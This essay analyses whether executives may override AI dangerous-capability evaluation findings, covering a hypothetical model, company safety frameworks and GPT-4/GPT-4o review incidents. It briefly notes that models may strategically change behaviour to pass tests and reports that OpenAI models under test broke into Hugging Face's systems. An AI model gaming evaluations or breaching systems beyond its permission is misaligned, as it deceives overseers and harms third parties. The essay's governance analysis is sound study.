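# Whether non-technical decision-makers can override technical evaluation findings in AI release and funding decisions

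## How a test result becomes a decision, and what counts as an override

Companies that build the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, test them before release for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. Safeguard evaluations measure how well the protections around a model stop people from using such abilities. The developer's staff run some of the tests, and outside bodies run others, including the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISI).

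The people who run the tests usually do not decide what happens next. A chief executive decides on release, a minister or procurement chief on a purchase, and an agency head on funding. An override occurs when that person goes against a finding or recommendation they had received. It is permissive if they release, buy or fund something evaluators had warned about, and restrictive if they block something evaluators had cleared.

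### From test to decision

The developer of Heron, a hypothetical AI model, has a safety framework, which is a set of published rules on what the company tests, which thresholds it uses and who decides on release. A threshold is a level of capability, set in advance, at which stricter rules apply. One of the thresholds is "can complete the attack", where "the attack" is a particular break-in on a company network, carried out from start to finish without human help. The evaluators build ten simulated attacks, and Heron completes three of them.

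The finding is only a score, 3 of 10, with no advice on what to do. Someone must now compare it with the threshold, whose wording is ambiguous. Heron has crossed the threshold if "can" means "has done it at least once", but not if it means "does it dependably". Suppose the safety team takes the first, stricter reading and recommends holding the release until a filter blocks requests for this kind of attack, then testing the filter. The chief executive receives this recommendation along with papers from the sales staff and the lawyers. She decides whether to release the model, and if she does, she also accepts whatever risk remains.

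*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the same path in the vocabulary of industrial safety standards. Analysts estimate how likely and how severe a harm is, and the organisation compares the estimate with criteria it set at the planning stage. If the risk is too high, the organisation adds protections and assesses the risk again, repeating these steps until it judges the risk acceptable. This judgement is called risk acceptance, and the organisation releases the system only after making it.

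Older industries put numbers on that judgement. As Ziosi and colleagues report, US aviation guidance allows failures that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which stand in for risk without measuring it. Nobody can work out from a result of "3 of 10" how many people would try the attack, how well their targets would defend themselves or how much damage would follow.

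A test finding alone never determines whether to release a model. To get from 3 of 10 to "do not release", someone has to estimate the harm and judge how much harm is tolerable given the benefits. A company can settle part of this early with a rule that any model over the threshold must wait. The finding and the rule together then give an answer, but the rule still contains the value judgement of the people who wrote it. They made that judgement before anyone knew which product it would delay, which is much of the reason to fix thresholds in advance.

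These judgements are hard. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) lists how much to value a human life, how much weight to give future generations and how cautious to be when uncertainty is high. Extreme harms add another difficulty. Safety engineers usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity, and, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out, the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. Even a negligible probability would then make the risk infinite, so no release could ever pass. The paper instead uses a principle from British safety regulation, "as low as reasonably practicable". Some risks are intolerable whatever the benefit and some are low enough to accept; anything in between is tolerable only once the developer has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. Someone still has to decide what is reasonable. If six more weeks of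 work would halve the failures of Heron's filter, running the attack test again would not settle whether the delay is worth it.

### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. If he is right, evaluators cannot supply only the facts and leave all the value judgments to leaders. No evidence verifies a hypothesis completely, so whoever accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We need a high degree of confidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but much less to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

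The Heron case shows the same thing in numbers. Here, a model counts as dangerous if it would succeed in half of all such attacks in the long run, and harmless if it would succeed in one in twenty. If the evaluators declare the threshold crossed at the first success in ten attempts, they will miss a dangerous model about once in a thousand times but wrongly flag a harmless one 40 per cent of the time. If they require five successes, they will almost never flag a harmless model but will miss a dangerous one 38 per cent of the time. Every cut-off in between leaves at least one of the two error rates above 5 per cent. Heron succeeded three times, so it crosses the threshold at the lower cut-off but not at the higher one.

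More attempts would make both errors less likely. With a hundred attacks and a cut-off at twenty successes, the probability of each falls below one in a million, but the evaluators have to pay for a hundred attacks. Toxicologists face the same constraint. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) puts the cost of a single two-year cancer study on 200 rats at roughly $3 million.

One objection is that scientists could report only the probability and let others accept or reject the hypothesis. Rudner replied that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that it is the right one, so scientists still have to make the same kind of judgement. I find Douglas's answer more persuasive because it comes from laboratory practice.

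In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they had fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of the female rats' livers three times and reached different tumour counts: for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The seven pathologists in 1990 disagreed on how to classify the slides and decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that review. Classifying every borderline slide as benign spares industry some needless regulation but puts public health at more risk, and classifying them all as malignant does the reverse. The tumour count a regulator receives already reflects the pathologists' choice between these risks.

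AI evaluators make choices of this kind too. Suppose that in one of Heron's seven failures, the simulated network crashed when the model had only the last step left. The finding is 3 of 10 if the evaluators count that run as a failure, 4 of 10 if they count it as a success, and 3 of 9 if they throw it out.

Philosophers still disagree about how widely the argument applies. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, concludes that an idealised reasoner would not have to make the relevant kind of value judgement, though in some cases it should. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for science advisers on pragmatic grounds. Her version fits AI evaluators better because they write for someone who is about to make a decision.

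In Douglas's account, values help to weigh the consequences of error, but wanting a claim to be true is still no reason to believe it. De Melo-Martín and Intemann observe in *The Risk of Using Inductive Risk to Challenge the Value-Free Ideal* that the argument from inductive risk shares an assumption with its opponents, that social values have no proper part in determining what the evidence is. Heron's chief executive may therefore argue that three successes are too few to justify a delay, but she may not deny that they occurred.

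But this argument is easy to abuse, because if what counts as "enough" evidence is a value judgement, a leader who dislikes a finding can always call the evidence insufficient. In a later essay, *Bullshit at the Interface of Science and Policy*, Douglas writes that critics often complain that a scientific claim falls short of "sound science", as if one standard of proof applied to every question, when none does. Usually they fear the consequences of acting on the claim and would rather not say so. She distinguishes this from suppression. When the Bush administration held that climate projections were too uncertain to justify mandatory emissions cuts, it made a political choice, and others could attack it as one. Refusing to release studies, by contrast, deprives opponents of the evidence they need to argue.

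Policymakers also sometimes obscure the value judgement in a decision and "fob it off on the scientists" to reduce their own accountability, according to one speaker in a discussion published by the University of Virginia School of Law. *Managing value‐laden judgements in regulatory science and risk assessment* (Elliott, 2019) asks that such judgements be as transparent as possible, reflect social and ethical priorities, and draw on engagement with the people they affect. Transparency alone would help considerably, because others can check a claim like "Three in ten is real, and I accept the risk because the filter will stop most attempts" but not one like "The science is not settled."

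### Ways to depart from an evaluation

A leader can also escape a finding without contradicting it. The table sorts the main ways, with Heron as the example.

| Departure | What happens with Heron | Override in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Override | The safety team advises waiting for the filter. The chief executive reads the advice and releases Heron without it. | Yes |
| Bypass | The company releases Heron before anyone has finished the attack test that its own rules call for. | No: she has no finding to go against |
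| Shortened testing | The evaluators planned ten attacks. Management cuts their time, they run three, and Heron fails all three. | No, unless the evaluators had advised against the cut |
| Suppression | A manager deletes "3 of 10" from the paper that goes to the board, and the board approves the release. | Not by the board, which never received the finding |
| Rewriting the threshold | After the result, the company changes "can complete the attack" to "completes at least half of the attacks". | No, unless the evaluators had advised against release |

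The strict sense of "override" deliberately covers only cases where someone has the finding or recommendation in hand and takes responsibility for going against it. Other departures can do more damage because they leave less to dispute. For example, if Heron's true success rate is 30 per cent, it will fail every attack in a shortened test of three about a third of the time, but every attack in a test of ten less than 3 per cent of the time. If the chief executive follows the reassuring finding from the shortened test, she has not formally overridden anyone.

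Rewriting a threshold is the hardest of these to judge, because a test can reveal that the threshold was badly drawn. For example, a company might learn that any student could complete Heron's attack with free software. It would then have a reason to change the threshold, and it could publish that reason and apply the new threshold to its next model. If it changes the threshold only for the model that has just crossed it, it loses the one advantage of having set the threshold early.

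Real cases tend to mix the categories, as in one that Mayo (1988) describes from the EPA. In 1980 and early 1981, the agency's staff prepared a recommendation on formaldehyde, a chemical that had caused cancer in rats. After the Reagan administration took office, the recommendation went to a new Administrator, Anne Gorsuch, who did not sign it. Members of the new staff instead reassessed the hazard data, and their version became a memorandum under the name of Dr. Todhunter, a new Assistant Administrator. According to Mayo, some of the changes were "blatant erasures" of the highest risk estimates in the earlier document. The memorandum also gave less weight to the positive rat studies and more to negative results.

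Leaving the recommendation unsigned was a permissive override, because it held back action on a chemical the staff had warned about. Erasing the highest estimates was suppression, at least for readers who saw only the new version. The change of emphasis is harder to classify. Scientists disagree about how far rat studies apply to humans, and a new reading of the same data can be honest. But there is enough reason to distrust this one, because it came from the office that had just declined to sign, in a document that no longer included the most alarming estimates.

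### Why "non-technical" describes a role

Todhunter had a doctorate and held a post in a new political administration. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, trained as a physicist and worked as an AI researcher. Neither man fits the stereotype of a layman who dismisses what he cannot understand. Defining "non-technical" as lacking a science degree would exclude many of the most important decisions.

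A decision-maker is "non-technical" here when they act on the authority of an office and not as one of the people who ran or assessed the test. An engineer who runs a company may understand the attack test better than the people who designed it, but her expertise does not make her decision to release a finding. If she thinks the test is wrong, she can identify the error and let the evaluators respond. Likewise, evaluators who go from "3 of 10" to "do not release" have added a view about how much harm is tolerable, and their technical training gives that view no special standing.

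### Who should have the last word

One reason to let leaders depart from findings is that tests contain errors. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts could plausibly have a long-run success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also noted significant disagreement about whether AI evaluations are valid, and raised the possibility that models may strategically change their behaviour to pass. Ziosi and colleagues add that outside testers who see only a model's outputs tend to miss risks, and that evaluators may fail to draw out everything a model can do.

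These flaws give a leader grounds to distrust a result. Most of them make a model look safer than it is, though some make it look more dangerous, as when a simulated network has weaker defences than a real one. On the whole, they give a chief executive more reason to hold back a model that passed than to release one that failed.

Each test also measures only one thing. Heron's attack test didn't measure whether the model would help hospitals repair their software, or whether it gives dangerous advice to people in distress. Someone has to combine such separate findings into an overall judgment, and Ziosi and colleagues find that company frameworks often omit how to do so or leave it implicit. Leaders may also point out that a rival's model can already do the same, which can be true and relevant. But every company can use this argument in turn, each adding a little to what the last one released,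 and Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk could climb this way without anyone noticing.

Dressel describes the concern that if experts' values shape scientific results, unelected experts partly prescribe what others decide. This is a good argument for a minister overriding evaluators, but a much weaker one for a chief executive, who is also unelected. In US aviation, a public agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, rather than leaving it to manufacturers.

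One reason to be suspicious when leaders override evaluation findings is that they may have a stake in the decision. A company earns money from a release and loses ground to competitors during a delay, and a minister may want to favour one supplier or punish another. Such pressures can also reach the evaluators. Ziosi and colleagues report that in many early audits described as "external", the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes veto the publication of negative results. If evaluators are under pressure to clear a model, a warning they still give deserves more weight, and a leader who sets it aside for commercial reasons has more to explain.

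Many decision-makers do not explain their overrides. An override with stated reasons may be mistaken, but people can check those reasons against what happens later. If Heron's chief executive writes that the filter will stop nine attempts in ten, someone can count how many it stops. Without a written reason, an outsider cannot tell whether she made a considered judgement or did the sales department a favour.

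## What company safety frameworks say about who decides

OpenAI's chief executive may release a model against the advice of the company's safety group. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group makes recommendations that company leadership "can approve or reject". Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Meta and xAI describe their procedures in less detail, but none clearly gives the people who test a model the power to stop its release.

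Most company safety frameworks stem from the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, where developers promised to publish them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the twelve that companies had published. Company staff generally run the tests, and outsiders take part when the company wants them to. Anthropic and OpenAI do best at letting third parties repeat evaluations, but even they reserve the right to decide whether to allow it.

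### OpenAI: an advisory group, the chief executive and the board

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the "Critical" threshold could open a new route to such harm. High models need sufficient safeguards before release, and Critical ones need them during development too. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

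Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of leaders from several parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory work or attacks on the model by human experts. Staff also write a Safeguards Report on how harm could occur, how well each protection works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, request more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose better ones.

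The advisory group's recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". It also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who settles the group's position when members disagree. An adviser who opposes a launch may therefore need to be reappointed by the person who wanted it. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot block a release by withholding its advice.

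The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from leadership, and the board may reverse a decision. State attorneys general have set conditions on how the committee works. But the framework does not require the committee's consent before a release. If the board withdraws a model after release, it cannot undo what users have already done with it.

OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, and employees may request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. For major releases, the company also promises to publish the test results and its reasons for deploying, with redactions where necessary. It does not promise to publish the group's recommendation, so leadership could overrule the group and publish its reasons for deploying without mentioning that the group had advised against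 it.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It commits the company to write down why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. This is an improvement because a later reader can check whether those conditions have arisen. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes, but the document refers back to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who decides on a release.

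### The rewrite announced in August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The following month, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), said the new version would bring monitoring, alignment and security measures together across training and deployment, but it proposed no change to who decides.

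Later announcements added checks but did not change who decides. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The company wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. These are the same bodies as in 2025, and the wording is, if anything, looser, since the 2025 text has the group review every release the framework covers. Nothing in the new wording suggests that the advisers have gained power, though a sentence in a blog post does not amend the framework.

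The testing staff changed more. An early beta version of OpenAI's framework assigned a dedicated Preparedness team to run evaluations and report regularly to the advisory group. OpenAI dissolved that team in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups, according to *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* linked the move to the company wanting to look lean before a stock market listing. If the groups that took over the tests also build or sell the models, the evaluators now answer to managers with a stake in the launch.

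### Anthropic: two executives, a board and a trust

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, the Capability Report and the Safeguards Report went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive whose duties included "approving relevant model training or deployment decisions". The two reached a conclusion, and the company sought feedback on it. They shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. The Trust received the decision before the release went ahead, along with the Safeguards Report and the feedback. The board had to approve changes to the policy, and the company consulted the Trust on them.

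Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the Responsible Scaling Officer was there to make decisions or to challenge the people who made them. If a release needed the officer's separate approval, the officer could hold up one that the chief executive wanted. If the officer and the chief executive decided together, nobody else in management had a standing duty to question them. By Stelling and colleagues' account, the board and the Trust received release decisions but did not have to consent to them. A board can usually overrule or dismiss a chief executive, but it would have to step in on its own initiative.

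Anthropic's staff had unusually good protection for making complaints. They could report breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and take complaints about the officer to board members, and the company promised to protect them from retaliation. These protections would help an evaluator if the chief executive had broken the policy, but would do little if the chief executive had used discretion that the policy allows.

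Version 3.0 took effect in February 2026 and widened that discretion. Version 2.2 had committed Anthropic to pause training more capable models when it lacked the required safeguards, though its language on models already in use was weaker. Stelling and colleagues note that the new version removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

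Before this change, leaders would have broken the policy if they kept training after evaluators found the required safeguards missing. Now whether they may continue also depends on how far ahead the company is, which evaluators have no special knowledge of. A serious argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone does not stop its rivals, so the most capable model may then come from a developer that takes fewer precautions. But the remaining commitment is weakest in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest, because the companies at the front seldom have a significant lead.

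### Google DeepMind, Amazon, Meta and xAI

Amazon's evaluators must report any result above the company's "Critical Capability Threshold" to senior leadership, which makes the go/no-go decision. The report goes to the senior vice president in charge of the team that developed the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. The senior vice president has an obvious interest in releasing the model. The other two have less reason to want a particular launch, which provides some protection, but they are still Amazon executives.

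Google DeepMind refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". An outsider cannot tell from this phrase who sits on them or whether they can stop a release. The company aims to inform government authorities if a model reaches one of its thresholds and poses a material risk to public safety, but it does not commit to publishing evaluation results.

Meta's framework mentions a leadership team and input from several disciplines. Meta commits to stop development if its protections fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios. xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", wording that could justify almost any decision. xAI also promised to share evaluation results, but then released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually report them.

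The table sets out the written rules. The entries for companies other than OpenAI follow Stelling and colleagues and describe the versions they assessed.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | Are reasons recorded or published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | The board | The group's reasoning is on record; reasons for major releases are public, with redactions |
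| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Internal and outside reviewers, with no standing committee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No specific power described; the board and the Trust receive the decision | Evaluation summaries are public; the board and the Trust see the reports |
| Google DeepMind | Outside experts, if the company wants them | Not specified beyond "appropriate corporate governance bodies" | No board risk committee | No commitment to publish evaluation results |
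| Amazon | Evaluation team reports results above the threshold | Senior leadership | No board risk committee | Model documentation, with little detail on what it will contain |
| Meta | Staff from several disciplines, and outside experts "where relevant" | A leadership team | No board risk committee | Model documentation, with little detail on what it will contain |
| xAI | No clear procedure | No clear procedure | No board risk committee | Promises public disclosure of risk assessments |

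### When a competitor has already released a comparable model

Some companies reserve the right to relax their safeguards in response to a rival's actions. OpenAI may do so if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Under a similar clause in version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer had dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, on the reasoning that the extra risk from Anthropic "would be small".

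The argument for these clauses is that strict safeguards prevent little harm when malicious users can get help elsewhere. If a poorly protected model can already help with a cyberattack, a strict filter on OpenAI's model will mostly send attackers to that other model. Meanwhile, legitimate users, such as people who defend hospital networks, lose access to a useful tool.

Stelling and colleagues object that such clauses tie a company's standards to what its competitors do rather than to how much harm a model could cause. Standards across the industry could then weaken together. Suppose OpenAI's filter stops 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filter stops 90. OpenAI could lower its figure to 91 and still be more protective than the rival. If another company then releases a model whose filter stops 80, OpenAI could drop to 81 and still be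 more protective than that company. The share of dangerous requests that get through would have risen from 1 in 100 to 19 in 100.

OpenAI's condition on overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition, and each step seems to add little risk when a rival's model is already available. Public acknowledgement is the most useful condition because outsiders can check whether it has happened.

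In OpenAI's ordinary procedure, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's release could therefore make the group more lenient without OpenAI invoking its competitor clause. The duty to acknowledge a change publicly does not apply to this step.

However, the framework's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Because that date is fixed, competitors' later releases cannot make a new model look harmless. Meta's "uniquely enable" test lacks this protection, since a second model with the same dangerous ability would not be unique.

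### How the frameworks scored on advice and challenge

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Each company received a score on each criterion from 0 per cent (no mention) to 100 per cent (the highest possible standard). Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider". One researcher scored governance, another scored the other three groups, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

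Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Meta scored 21, Google DeepMind 20, Amazon 18 and xAI 16. The median of all twelve companies was 18. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54.

The gap between typical and best practice was widest in governance, where the median score was 20 per cent and a framework combining the best provisions would score 75 per cent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the companies may have failed to adopt known methods, since banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent for setting out how they make go/no-go decisions, but scores were much lower for setting out who may question those decisions.

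| Criterion | Best score | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| An executive responsible for risk | Anthropic, 75% | Eight companies scored 0% |
| A committee that advises management | OpenAI, 90% | Meta and Naver scored 25%, Anthropic 10% |
| People who can challenge management | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA, 50% | Seven companies scored 10% or less |
| A board committee that oversees risk | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Anthropic scored 25%, the other nine 10% or less |
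| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven companies, including OpenAI, Amazon and Meta, scored 0% |

These scores measure what companies have written down, and an arrangement with little power can score highly. OpenAI scored 90 per cent for an advisory group, though the company's leadership appoints the group's members and can reject its advice. NVIDIA scored 50 per cent for challenge based on interviews in which its engineers discuss capabilities and threats. These interviews may inform managers, but they do not give engineers the right to object to a launch. The written policy of Naver, a South Korean internet company, goes further than most by giving the final decision to its board or risk management committee.

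Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less in practice than it publishes, and that other graders might score the same passages differently. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came second in governance.

All twelve companies scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports. OpenAI has since accepted some limits. It signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, according to thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, reports that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish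 it independently. These terms make it harder for OpenAI to suppress findings, but they give Apollo no say over whether a model is released.

### May leaders decide against the evaluators under their own rules?

OpenAI's framework lets non-technical decision-makers override technical findings, within one limit. The company must not release a model at the High threshold until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The chief executive would break the framework by releasing a model while accepting that the risk was still too high, but may disagree with the advisory group's judgment that the safeguards are insufficient. Staff set a target for each safeguard, but the framework contains no figure for what is sufficient overall. If Heron, the hypothetical model from the previous section, belonged to OpenAI and had a filter that stopped nine attempts in ten, the chief executive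 could overrule the group on whether its safeguards were sufficient and remain within the rules.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could likewise reject their staff's conclusions. But to openly keep training more capable models without the required safeguards, they first had to lower the requirements, for instance through the competitor clause. Version 3.0 removed much of that restriction.

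Amazon's senior leaders may overrule their evaluators, who have a duty to report but no veto. Meta's leaders must stop development once they accept that a model uniquely enables a catastrophe and that their protections have failed, but they may disagree with evaluators on either point. xAI has made so few commitments about its decisions that its leaders would be unlikely to break any by overriding evaluators. Google DeepMind's framework does not identify who decides, so it is unclear whether leaders may override evaluators there.

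Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own safety framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to make their commitments vague.

Leaders may also be able to change a rule that constrains them. OpenAI handles amendments to its *Preparedness Framework* the same way it handles releases. The advisory group reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was stricter, because the chief executive needed the board's approval to change it.

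## GPT-4 and GPT-4o: one review skipped, one shortened, one overruled

In 2022 Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India before the two companies' joint safety board had reviewed the test. In May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o after fitting its catastrophic-risk tests into a single week. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o although some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. Of the three cases, only the 2025 release comes close to a strict override.

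### GPT-4 in Bing: a trial before the review

Microsoft and OpenAI established the processes of their Deployment Safety Board in 2021, according to Microsoft's paper for the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit. The companies agreed on capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release or its use in a product. Staff prepared documents for the board on the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. Where appropriate, this work included simulated attacks and tests by outsiders. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of the finished product.

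In a June 2024 New York Times article (Roose, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned from OpenAI that April, said Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which was still unreleased. He had heard that Microsoft did not have the board's approval, and that the board learned of the tests through reports of Bing behaving strangely and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

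Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, first said that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he said that Bing had run "a small flight", meaning a trial on live users, that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. He also said that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later. The NZ Herald republished the article's first version, which includes Shaw's denial but not his correction.

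Shaw's correction is strong evidence because Microsoft had good reason to stand by its denial. But he confirmed only that Bing had used the model and that the review had not happened beforehand. The claim that the board knew about the tests and let the rollout continue still rests on Kokotajlo's secondhand account.

It is also hard to attribute Bing's strange behaviour to GPT-4. Users in India appear to have encountered it months before it became notorious in the United States (Fortune, 2023). However, Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using "earlier models", so some of those users may have been talking to an older system.

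Microsoft bypassed the board in the India trial rather than overruling it, because the board had not yet made a finding. Later approval does not make up for this. A board can easily ask for a better filter or a smaller group of users before a trial starts, but by the time this board approved the tests, people had already used the model.

Neither Kokotajlo nor Shaw identified the person who started the trial. An executive may have chosen to avoid the board, or a product team may have thought the experiment was too small to count as a release. Penalties might deter an executive who knows the rule from doing this again, but stopping a team that does not realise the rule applies requires a technical barrier, such as servers that cannot run a model without the board's approval.

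### What OpenAI's directors heard about the reviews

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not tell the company's directors about the India trial, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. In winter 2022 he told them the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the safety board had approved only one.

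Similar allegations came up in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had once wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, as Futurism's *Under Oath* recounts. Musk's lawyer also claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one, according to the Piedmont Exedra.

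Murati was under oath, whereas the claim about GPT-4 Turbo came from a lawyer arguing one side of a case. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal. The verdict does not settle what Altman told Murati, because the suit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders.

If these accounts are right, the problem is more serious than the small size of the India trial suggests. OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decisions only if it knows what happened. A director who believes that the safety board approved all three enhancements has no reason to ask about the two it didn't approve. Executives can therefore escape oversight by misreporting a review, without having to argue with anyone.

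David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, assumed for his analysis that the GPT-4 Turbo allegation was true. He said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. This seems right whatever one thinks of the lawsuit, because a harmless outcome would show that the company had been lucky with one model, and the next unreviewed model might be more dangerous.

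### GPT-4o: one week for the catastrophic-risk tests

In the summer of 2023, OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was its first big chance to apply the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet it. The testers finished in one week, despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the newspaper's three anonymous sources.

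OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. A representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said that one week was enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it. OpenAI said it would allow more time in future.

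The representative also said that in April he had agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Murati. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. He said the team began rehearsing the tests a few weeks before the launch and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready. This cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

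OpenAI published its risk ratings in the GPT-4o system card in August 2024, three months after the launch. It rated the model low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, and medium risk for persuasion because the model's text had marginally crossed the threshold from low. The overall rating was therefore medium, the highest rating at which OpenAI's framework then allowed a release.

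None of this shows that leaders overruled a finding. The newspaper's sources did not claim that a test had produced an alarming result, and even the dismayed employees had expected the model to pass. They objected to how little time the testers had to find a problem, but the preparedness team's representative had planned for the short schedule with executives and considered it sufficient, so calling it an "override" would be a stretch.

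OpenAI had an earlier version in reserve, which makes the party less damning, because there could have been a launch to celebrate even if the newer version had failed. The fallback also gave executives less reason to play down a bad result, since they could have accepted it and still launched on time.

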